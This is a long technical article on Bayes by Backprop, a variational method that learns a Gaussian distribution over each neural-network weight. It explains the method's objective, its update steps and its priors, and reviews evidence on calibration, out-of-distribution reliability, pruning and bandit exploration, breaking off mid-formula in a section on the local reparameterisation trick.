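# Bayes by Backprop: when a distribution over every weight makes a neural network better calibrated and more reliable on unfamiliar data

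## Weight uncertainty and how reliability is measured

In 2015, Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced Bayes by Backprop, a method for training neural networks in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. To make a prediction, a user draws several sets of weights from these distributions, runs the network once with each set and averages the outputs. The method belongs to Bayesian deep learning, which treats a network's weights as unknown quantities that the training data only partly determine.

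Researchers usually learn a distribution over a network's weights to make its predictions more reliable. An ordinary network can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Averaging the predictions from many plausible sets of weights should lower that probability wherever the predictions differ. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether it does, and on whether it works better than methods that need less computation.

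### Where a network's confidence comes from

A deterministic network has one fixed value per weight. When it classifies an input, its last layer produces one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest softmax probability is the network's confidence. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.982. Softmax only makes the outputs positive and sum to one, so any match between 0.982 and the real chance of being right has to come from training.

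Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. The expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so minimising it should produce well-calibrated confidence. But once a large network classifies almost every example in a finite training set correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test images got worse. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with poorer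 confidence estimates, though the experiments did not establish cause.

That picture dates from 2017 and does not hold for every newer network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the more recent designs were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. The older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with a gap of only 0.038. Bayesian methods that average over weights tend to lower confidence, which improves the calibration of an overconfident network but can worsen that of an underconfident one.

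Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number α drives a ReLU network's confidence towards one, under a mild condition on the weights. The units of a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. As α grows, the scaled input eventually stays within one piece, where each logit changes linearly with α and the logit with the largest slope pulls away from the rest. For example, if there are two classes with logits 2α and α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Dividing all logits by a constant only delays this. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are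 bounded.

### From one set of weights to a distribution

Write w for all the weights of a network and D for the training set, which consists of inputs x_i with labels y_i. A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior p(w), a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels, multiplied over all examples. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

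p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

*Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary training gives the maximum-likelihood weights when it minimises the loss alone. Adding a penalty such as weight decay gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the highest point of the posterior. Many papers therefore label the deterministic baseline "MAP". The MAP estimate ignores every other set of weights, including those that fit the data nearly as well.

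The Bayesian prediction keeps them all, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw = E[p(y|x,w)]

Suppose a network has only two possible sets of weights, A and B, with prior probability 0.5 each. A gives the training labels a probability of 0.08 and B gives them 0.02. Then p(D) = 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, and the posterior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a new image and B gives it 0.3, the averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, while the MAP network uses only A and predicts 0.9.

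In a real network, the sum over two cases becomes an integral over every possible value of every weight, and the denominator p(D) is one such integral. Trying ten values for each of a thousand weights would take 10^1000 runs through the training data, and useful networks have millions of weights or more. No formula gives the integral directly, because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights and the posterior has many separate peaks. Even if the posterior were known, making a prediction would require another integral over the same space.

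Approximations come in two broad families. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), draw samples that follow the true posterior ever more closely the longer they run, at great expense. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, which turns the integral into an optimisation problem. Bayes by Backprop takes the second route, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Either way, the predictive integral becomes a plain average over S sampled sets of weights:

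p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y|x,w_s)

This is model averaging. Drawing more samples makes the average more precise, but it cannot repair a poor approximation to the posterior.

### Noise in the data and ignorance about the weights

A classifier can give a 50:50 prediction for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data themselves. For example, a scrawled digit may look so much like both a 1 and a 7 that human annotators disagree about it, and more training data would not settle the matter. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the weights and shrinks as data accumulate. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat. It has trouble with cats because it was trained on only one, and more cat pictures would fix this.

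A single deterministic network outputs one probability vector, which does not separate the two. Several weight samples make a separation possible, by way of entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its maximum for two classes is ln 2 = 0.693. The entropy of the averaged prediction represents total uncertainty. The average of the entropies of the individual samples represents the aleatoric part. Their difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it represents the epistemic part:

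mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Two weight samples might predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) for the same image, or they might both predict (0.5, 0.5).

| Predictions of the two samples | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
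| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both rows have the same averaged prediction. In the first, the two sets of weights give near-certain but conflicting answers, so almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the second, they give similarly uncertain answers, which indicates that the image itself is ambiguous.

Uncertainty splits the same way in regression, where the output is a number. If the network predicts a mean and a variance for each weight sample, the total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means, and the second term is the epistemic part. For example, two samples with means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5, give a total variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, of which 1 is epistemic.

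Mutual information measures disagreement among the samples a method produces. If the approximate posterior is too narrow, the samples agree and epistemic uncertainty looks small even on strange inputs. The estimate can't be checked against a "true" value, because epistemic uncertainty depends on the model as well as the data. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a network learns aleatoric uncertainty from the training data, so that estimate means little outside the data's range.

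### Scores for confidence

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Because confidence is continuous, hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and the usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) then compares accuracy and average confidence within each bin and weights each gap by the bin's share of the n predictions:

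ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 51 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85. Forty have confidence 0.65, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

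That figure does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) proposed a signed ECE, which averages accuracy minus confidence across bins without taking absolute values. Here it is −0.06, and the negative sign indicates overconfidence. However, opposite errors in different bins cancel. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, the second bin would have contributed +0.06, making the signed score zero and the ordinary ECE 0.12. Seligmann and colleagues found such cancellation rare in practice, because most of their models were overconfident in almost every bin or underconfident in almost every bin, but they report both scores.

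Errors can also cancel inside a bin, where neither version detects them, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might hold 50 predictions at confidence 0.92, of which 49 are right, and 50 at confidence 0.98, of which 46 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin contributes nothing to the error. If the bin is split at 0.95, each half shows a gap of 0.06. The result therefore depends on the number of bins. Using more bins doesn't solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer predictions and its accuracy varies more by chance. A better estimator doesn't fully solve it either, because according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the version of ECE that squares the gaps without making assumptions about the data. Small differences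 in ECE between two papers, or between two methods on a small test set, are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

A useless predictor can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Suppose 90% of patients are healthy and a program predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The same is true of any classifier that returns the class frequencies for every input.

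Proper scoring rules close this loophole. A scoring rule is proper if, in expectation, nothing scores better than the true probabilities. NLL is one. The program above has an average NLL of 0.325. A diagnostic model that gives 0.99 to its chosen answer and is right 99% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.056. The Brier score is another proper rule. It averages the squared differences between the K predicted class probabilities and the true label, written as one for the correct class and zero for the others:

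Brier = (1/K) Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

On this score the program gets 0.09 and the diagnostic model about 0.01, where lower is better.

The NLL penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.01, that example adds 4.6 to the NLL before averaging. At 0.0001 it adds 9.2, so a handful of extreme mistakes can dominate the NLL of a whole test set. The same change raises the two-class Brier score only from 0.98 to just under 1, so the score barely distinguishes a classifier that treats a rare event as unlikely from one that treats it as practically impossible. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list both drawbacks in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* A method can improve either score by classifying more accurately, by stating better confidence, or both, so accuracy and ECE usually appear alongside them.

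A network's uncertainty can be used to flag inputs from outside the training classes or predictions that are likely to be wrong. Each input gets a score, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, and a high score should flag it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the score separates inputs that should be flagged from those that should not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a high value does not imply calibration. If every familiar image had an entropy of 0.001 and every unfamiliar one 0.002, AUROC would be 1 even though the network was almost certain of every answer. An AUROC result also applies only to the pair of datasets tested.

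### Shifted inputs and inputs from no known class

Unfamiliar data come in two kinds, which need different scores to measure reliability. Under distribution shift, the inputs look different from the training data but still belong to the training classes, like a rotated or blurred photograph of a 7. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the narrower sense of the term, belongs to none of the classes, like a letter given to a digit classifier.

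A shifted input still has a correct label, so accuracy, ECE, NLL and Brier score can all be computed. Accuracy normally falls under shift, and a reliable network's confidence should fall by about the same amount. An OOD input belongs to none of the network's classes, so every answer the network can give is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues therefore evaluate OOD inputs with measures that need no labels, mainly the entropy and confidence of the predictions, with high entropy being the desired result. A network that is reliable on blurred digits may not be reliable on letters.

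Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the other everyday objects in CIFAR-100 are "near" OOD inputs and handwritten digits are "far" ones. In regression, which has no classes, an OOD input is one outside the range of the training data, such as x = 6 when training covered only −4 to 4.

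The literature does not use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) consistently. Seligmann and colleagues use "o.o.d." for shifted data from the known classes, and Valdenegro-Toro would count a dog of an unseen breed as OOD even for a classifier of dogs and cats. A claim that a method "works on OOD data" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which inputs the test contained.

### The rival methods

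Bayes by Backprop takes more computation than simpler ways of improving a network's probabilities, so it should be compared with them. One of these is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one number T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits of 4 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.881 instead of 0.982. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy cannot change, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses. The correction suits data like those used to choose T. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 in tests by Hekler and colleagues, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, found that it barely changed the error under heavy cloud (0.403 against 0.400).

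Dropout limits overfitting by setting a random fraction of a network's activations to zero during training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at prediction time and averages several runs. Each random pattern of zeros acts as one sample from an approximate posterior, and the method adds no parameters.

A deep ensemble consists of several deterministic networks, typically five to ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their output probabilities. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make predictions. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but Seligmann and colleagues regard them as a rough approximation to the posterior. On this view,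 an ensemble represents the posterior by single points at several of its peaks, while Bayes by Backprop describes the region around one peak.

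## How Bayes by Backprop trains a distribution over weights

Bayes by Backprop trains a Gaussian for each weight, an idea researchers introduced in 1993 as a form of data compression.

### From noisy weights to sampled gradients

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposes a way to stop networks from overfitting small datasets. It argues that a network generalises well when its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs for the training examples. To limit that information, the method gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, and penalises precise weights. Noise in an important weight makes the predictions worse, so training keeps that weight's variance small while letting the variance of unimportant weights grow.

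A network with random weights has random outputs, so training it involves calculating the expected error of those outputs. Hinton and van Camp could calculate this exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear output units. They used their method to train a network with 521 weights on 105 peptide molecules, each described by 128 measurements. On 420 other molecules, the network's squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The ratio was 0.967 when the same network was trained without any penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay.

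Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, estimated the expected error from sampled weights instead of calculating it exactly, which made the method usable for most kinds of network. He tested it on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, with a recurrent network of 139,536 weights. The network got 23.8% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 27.1% after ordinary training and 25.4% when every weight had the same fixed amount of noise. The exact gradient for a weight's variance requires second derivatives of the loss, but Graves used squared first derivatives instead. This makes the estimate biased, because the two agree on average only if the network models the data perfectly.

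*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) removed this bias with a gradient estimate that needs only first derivatives and, on average, equals the true gradient. The estimate doesn't need a formula for the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior, so the user can choose almost any prior. Other researchers had already used the same sampling method for the hidden units of generative models, but a network has far more weights than hidden units.

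### The training objective

Bayes by Backprop approximates the posterior over the weights w with q(w|θ), a product of independent Gaussians, one per weight, where θ contains all their means and standard deviations. This independence is called the mean-field assumption, and it affects the resulting uncertainty. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still lists Bayes by Backprop among the standard mean-field methods.

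Training should bring q as close as possible to the true weight posterior p(w|D). The KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL[q(w|θ) || p(w|D)] = E_q[log q(w|θ) − log p(w|D)]

E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. This quantity is impossible to compute directly, because p(w|D) contains the intractable integral p(D). Bayes' rule separates that integral from the rest:

log p(w|D) = log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log p(D)

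Substituting this into the first equation and grouping the terms gives

KL[q(w|θ) || p(w|D)] = KL[q(w|θ) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)] + log p(D)

The last term does not depend on θ, so changing the means and standard deviations cannot affect it. Minimising the divergence from the posterior is therefore the same as minimising the other two terms:

F(θ) = KL[q(w|θ) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D|w)]

Blundell and colleagues call the first term the complexity cost, which grows as q moves away from the prior, and the second the likelihood cost, which grows as the sampled networks fit the training labels less well. A KL divergence is never negative, so −F can never exceed log p(D), the log evidence. This is why −F is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

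A model with a single weight shows the trade-off. Suppose y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the prior on w is N(0, 1), and the only observation is x = 1, y = 1. The exact posterior is then a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 (standard deviation 0.707). The table compares this posterior with an approximation that has the right mean but is much too narrow. The loss values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits).

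| Approximate posterior | Complexity cost | Likelihood cost | F | KL from the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.127 | 1.697 | 1.052 | 2.749 | 1.23 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.707 | 0.222 | 1.294 | 1.516 | 0 |

The narrow distribution fits the observation slightly better because its samples stay close to 0.5, but its higher complexity cost outweighs this. In the second row, F equals −log p(D), its lowest possible value. For a real network, p(D) and the last column are unknown, so we can tell from a falling F that q is approaching the posterior, but not how far away it still is.

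Hinton and van Camp reached the same kind of objective through data compression. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender uses a network to send the labels in as few bits as possible. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so the likelihood term is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the weights.

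The sender must also transmit the weights. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one set of weights from q, then transmits it in a code built from the prior, which takes a message of length −log p(w). After decoding the labels, the receiver can repeat the training, reconstruct q and work out which random bits the sender used. This recovers −log q(w) worth of information, which is subtracted from the message length. The average net length is E_q[log q(w|θ) − log p(w)], exactly the complexity cost. A weight whose distribution equals the prior adds nothing to this average. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits-back" argument to work by Wallace in 1990.

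On this reading, the objective should discourage memorisation, and Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that it does. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits with random labels. A network trained in the ordinary way can memorise such labels, but with the variational objective, the weights ended up containing no information about them.

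The objective did poorly as a compression method, however. Sending the 60,000 MNIST training labels without any model takes 199 kilobits. The best variational code that Blier and Ollivier found needed 22.2 kilobits, while a code built from ordinary networks needed 4.1. The second code is built by training a network on the labels sent so far, using it to encode the next batch, and repeating. On CIFAR-10, the variational code needed 89.0 kilobits and the other code needed 45.3. Since F is the length of the variational code, its minimum was far above the length that the same data allow. Blier and Ollivier suggest that this might explain why variational training often gives worse test accuracy than ordinary training.

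The network with the lowest F is not always the most useful. In the peptide experiment, that network had almost all its weights equal and predicted no better than the average. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the compression principle or for their way of applying it. They got their good result by starting the penalty at 5% of its full strength and raising it in steps.

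Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ran into the opposite problem, in which the objective favoured the better network but gradient descent failed to find it. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network with hand-built starting weights had a complexity term of about 870 bits and classified every test string outside the training range correctly. Training from random weights ended with a complexity term of 2.8 million bits and 60.4% accuracy on those strings, barely better than the 56.4% of ordinary training.

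### One update, step by step

Minimising F by gradient descent requires the gradient of an average over random weights, which is difficult because the distribution of those weights depends on the parameters being trained. Blundell and colleagues use the reparameterisation trick, writing each weight as w = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian N(0, 1). The distribution of ε is fixed, and for a given ε the weight is a differentiable function of μ and σ.

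A standard deviation must be positive, but a gradient step could push it below zero. The algorithm therefore trains an unrestricted number ρ and sets σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)). One update has five steps:

1. Draw a value of ε for each weight from N(0, 1).
2. Set w = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) · ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute f = log q(w|θ) − log p(w) − log p(D|w). The average of f over many draws is F.
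4. Compute the two gradients:

   Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ

   Δρ = ∂f/∂w · ε / (1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ

5. With a learning rate α, replace μ by μ − αΔμ and ρ by ρ − αΔρ.

The factor ε / (1 + exp(−ρ)) is the derivative of w with respect to ρ. Each gradient has a second term because f contains log q, which depends on μ and ρ directly as well as through w. Both gradients contain ∂f/∂w, and ordinary backpropagation computes the part of it that comes from the data, so existing training code needs few changes.

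The one-weight model from the table shows what a single update does. Suppose the current values are μ = 0.5 and ρ = −2, and the draw is ε = 1. Then σ = log(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.127 and w = 0.5 + 0.127 = 0.627. Leaving out constants, the function to differentiate is

f = −log σ − (w − μ)²/(2σ²) + w²/2 + (1 − w)²/2

The first two terms come from log q, the third from the prior and the last from the observation. The derivative with respect to w is −ε/σ + w − (1 − w) = −7.879 + 0.254 = −7.625. The direct derivative with respect to μ is ε/σ = 7.879. They add up to

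Δμ = −7.625 + 7.879 = 0.254

For ρ, the factor ε / (1 + exp(−ρ)) is 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.119. The direct derivative is proportional to (ε² − 1)/σ, which is zero when ε = 1. So

Δρ = −7.625 × 0.119 + 0 = −0.909

With a learning rate of 0.1, μ falls from 0.5 to 0.475 and ρ rises from −2 to −1.909, which widens σ from 0.127 to 0.138. This brings σ closer to the exact posterior's standard deviation of 0.707, but moves μ away from the correct mean of 0.5. The gradient for μ in this model is Δμ = 2w − 1, which averages zero when μ = 0.5, so its value here was entirely sampling noise. A draw of ε = −1 would have given −0.254. Such noise averages out over many updates, but it slows the training of large networks.

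For the same weight, Graves's approximation replaces the second derivative of the observation's loss, which is exactly 1, with the squared first derivative. This is (1 − w)², which averages 0.25 + σ² when μ = 0.5. Training then settles at a variance of 0.554 instead of 0.5. The error is small here, but more sampling would not remove it.

In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) started training with the mean of every weight at zero and its standard deviation equal to the prior's. A deterministic network starts from random weights, because if they were all zero, its hidden units would all receive the same updates and it could not learn properly. In Bayes by Backprop, the sampled noise makes the units differ from the first step, even when every mean is zero.

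Each weight now has two trainable numbers, which doubles the parameter count. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also notes considerable extra computation in both training and prediction. Graves avoided the extra computation at prediction time by using only the mean weights, which he found worked well in practice. However, this removes model averaging and any measure of disagreement between weight samples.

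### A prior with two widths

Most weights in a large network contribute little and could be near zero, while a few need to be large. One Gaussian prior describes this badly. If it is wide, it hardly pulls the unneeded weights towards zero, and if it is narrow, it penalises the useful ones heavily. Blundell and colleagues combined two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

p(w) = Π_j [π N(w_j | 0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(w_j | 0, σ₂²)]

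The product runs over all the weights, π is the share of the wide component, and σ₁ is larger than σ₂. This prior is easy to use with the sampled objective because step 3 only evaluates log p(w) at the sampled weights. The KL divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture has no simple formula, so Hinton and van Camp, who also used a mixture prior, had to replace the divergence with an upper bound.

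For example, with π = 0.5, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025, values from the range that Blundell and colleagues searched, moving a weight from 0 to 0.5 raises its penalty −log p(w) by 6.1 nats. Under N(0, 1) alone, the same move raises the penalty by only 0.125 nats, so the weight is barely pulled towards zero. Under the narrow Gaussian alone, it raises the penalty by more than 20,000 nats, which would rule out large weights. Once a weight is outside the mixture's narrow peak, moving it further from zero adds little to the penalty, with a move from 0.5 to 1 adding 0.375 nats.

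It is less clear whether the prior should be learned from the data. Blundell and colleagues tried this and got worse results. They explain that the prior's few parameters adapt faster than the many means and standard deviations, so the prior quickly fits the poor weight values from the start of training and then keeps the weights close to them. Graves reset the prior to its best-fitting values after every update, and this gave his lowest error before pruning. Shaw and colleagues also trained a mixture prior, but in a small test network it collapsed to a single peak, which they suspect is one reason training missed the low-loss solution.

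Blundell and colleagues kept the prior fixed during training and chose it from 27 mixtures by validation error. There is no standard setting for the prior. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes give default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5, which makes the narrow component at least 40 times as wide as any narrow component Blundell and colleagues tried.

### Sharing the complexity cost among minibatches

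Networks train on small batches of examples, and each batch supplies its own part of the likelihood cost. The complexity cost belongs to the dataset as a whole. Counting it in full at every step would make the prior far too strong, so each of the M minibatches in a pass through the data gets a share c_i, and the shares add up to one:

F_i = c_i · KL[q(w|θ) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D_i|w)]

Graves used equal shares of 1/M. His reason comes from the compression argument: the sender transmits the weights once for the whole dataset, but has to encode the labels of every batch. Blundell and colleagues found that unequal shares worked well:

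c_i = 2^(M−i) / (2^M − 1)

With four minibatches, the shares of the complexity cost are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Splitting 50,000 images into batches of 128 gives 391 minibatches. The first gets half the complexity cost, and the first ten together get 99.9%, so the remaining updates in the pass depend almost entirely on the data. Blundell and colleagues considered this scheme most useful early in training, when the data have not yet changed the weights much.

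Either scheme counts the KL term once per pass, so the objective is still F. Multiplying the whole KL term by a factor below one, as many later studies do, changes the objective. Code can also change it by accident. Software often averages the log-likelihood over a batch instead of summing it, and the KL term must then be divided by the batch size too. Without that division, the KL term gets 128 times its proper weight when the batch size is 128.

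### What the 2015 experiments measured

Blundell and colleagues tested the method on MNIST classification, a regression curve and a decision problem about mushrooms. For MNIST, they trained plain networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 images and used another 10,000 to choose settings. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 test images that each network got wrong.

| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
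|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

At 1,200 units, the mixture prior beat dropout by 0.04 percentage points, or four images. The standard error is about 0.11 points, so this difference is too small to separate the two methods. Changing the prior made a much larger difference. With a single Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop did worse than plain SGD at both larger sizes, and its error increased with network size. The reduction in error therefore depended on the mixture prior, which the researchers had selected with validation data, and not just on having a distribution over the weights.

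These results concern only accuracy. The paper reports no calibration metrics and includes no tests of the classifiers on shifted images or on images from outside the ten digit classes. Its claim that ordinary networks are overconfident where data are missing is based on the regression example.

The learned standard deviations were also useful for pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights by their signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ. A low ratio means that the weight's mean is close to zero relative to its standard deviation, so setting the weight to zero should do little harm. They started from a network with 2.4 million weights and an error of 1.24%. Removing 75% of the weights left the error unchanged, removing 95% raised it to 1.29%, and removing 98% raised it to 1.39%. The starting error differs from the one in the table because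 they took this network from the end of training, not from the point with the best validation result.

Graves had used the same ratio to prune weights four years earlier. Blundell and colleagues wrote that he pruned at most 11% of the weights, but he reported networks that kept as few as 11.5%. When he kept 22.3%, the error on speech rose only from 23.8% to 24.0%, and it fell to 23.3% after retraining. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues pruned a larger share of the weights from a network 17 times as large, without retraining.

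For the regression test, Blundell and colleagues drew noisy points from a wavy curve and fitted both a Bayesian and an ordinary network. Where there were no training points, the ordinary network predicted a single continuation of the curve, and its predicted variance fell to zero. The Bayesian network's interquartile range, which covers the middle half of its predictions, widened there, as it should with a weight posterior. The evidence is limited to two plots for a one-input problem, with no measure of how often the true curve fell inside the range.

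The third experiment used weight uncertainty to guide exploration. A program is given a mushroom's features and chooses whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points. Eating a poisonous one loses 35 points half the time and earns 5 otherwise, an average of −15. Declining earns nothing. The program receives the result only if it eats, so if it declines too often, it gets too little data to learn from.

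Blundell and colleagues used Thompson sampling, in which the program draws weights from q and takes the action that looks best under that draw. They averaged over two draws. If the weights are uncertain, the draws differ and the program tries different actions. As data accumulate, the draws and the decisions become more consistent. In results averaged over five runs, this program soon made almost no mistakes. A greedy program that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 mushrooms. Another program, which chose at random 5% of the time, kept exploring more than it needed to.

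Lipton and colleagues had similar success with a program that books cinema tickets through conversation. It completed about 50% of simulated bookings, compared with 27% for a standard program that explored at random. Both programs learned only after the researchers had supplied 100 conversations from a simple rule-based system, some of them successful.

The mushroom result did not carry over to a broader set of decision problems. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared more than 50 configurations of Bayesian and ordinary methods, measuring the reward each lost as a percentage of the reward lost by choosing at random. On the mushroom problem, Bayes by Backprop lost 3.6% and a greedy network lost 6.7%. On the Statlog problem, Bayes by Backprop lost 12.6% and the greedy network lost 2.9%. Tuning Bayes by Backprop on Statlog itself cut its loss there to 1.9%,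 but across all the problems even its best-ranked version finished in the bottom half.

To find the cause, Riquelme and colleagues applied the method to a linear model, where they could calculate both the exact posterior and the best mean-field approximation. Bayes by Backprop always did worse than that approximation, though longer training narrowed the gap. The amount of training mattered far more than the difference between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior. A program that must act after every few observations has no time to finish training, and the standard deviations it has learned so far determine which data it collects next. By contrast, an image classifier that trains once on a fixed dataset can keep training until F stops falling.

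## Gradient noise and computational cost

Bayes by Backprop usually draws one set of weights per minibatch, so every example in the batch gets the same noise. In the one-weight model y = wx, with a batch of 128 observations all at x = 1, the data's average gradient for μ is w minus the mean label. Since w = μ + σε, with σ = 0.127, the draw shifts this gradient by 0.127ε, whatever the batch size. If each observation had its own draw, the shifts would mostly cancel, and their average would have a standard deviation of 0.127/√128 = 0.011.

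Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, derived the general rule for a batch of M examples:

variance of the batch average = V/M + C(M − 1)/M

V is the variance for a single example, and C is the covariance between two examples, which measures how much their errors vary together. Suppose V = 100 and C = 1. A batch of 100 has a variance of 1.99 and a batch of 10,000 has a variance of 1.01, so making the batch a hundred times larger only about halves the variance. With C = 0, the variance would fall from 1 to 0.01.

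Drawing separate weights for each example makes C zero, but it is very slow. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a batch of 128 would need 128 million random numbers for that layer alone. The layer's single large matrix multiplication, which graphics processors handle efficiently, would also become 128 small ones.

### Sampling pre-activations instead of weights

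The local reparameterisation trick of Kingma and colleagues gives each example its own noise with far fewer random numbers. A unit's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs, before the ReLU or other nonlinearity. The weights affect the network's output only through these sums, and a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed inputs is itself Gaussian. For example m with inputs a_mi, the pre-activation of unit j has mean γ_mj and variance δ_mj:

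γ_mj = Σ_i a_mi μ_ij

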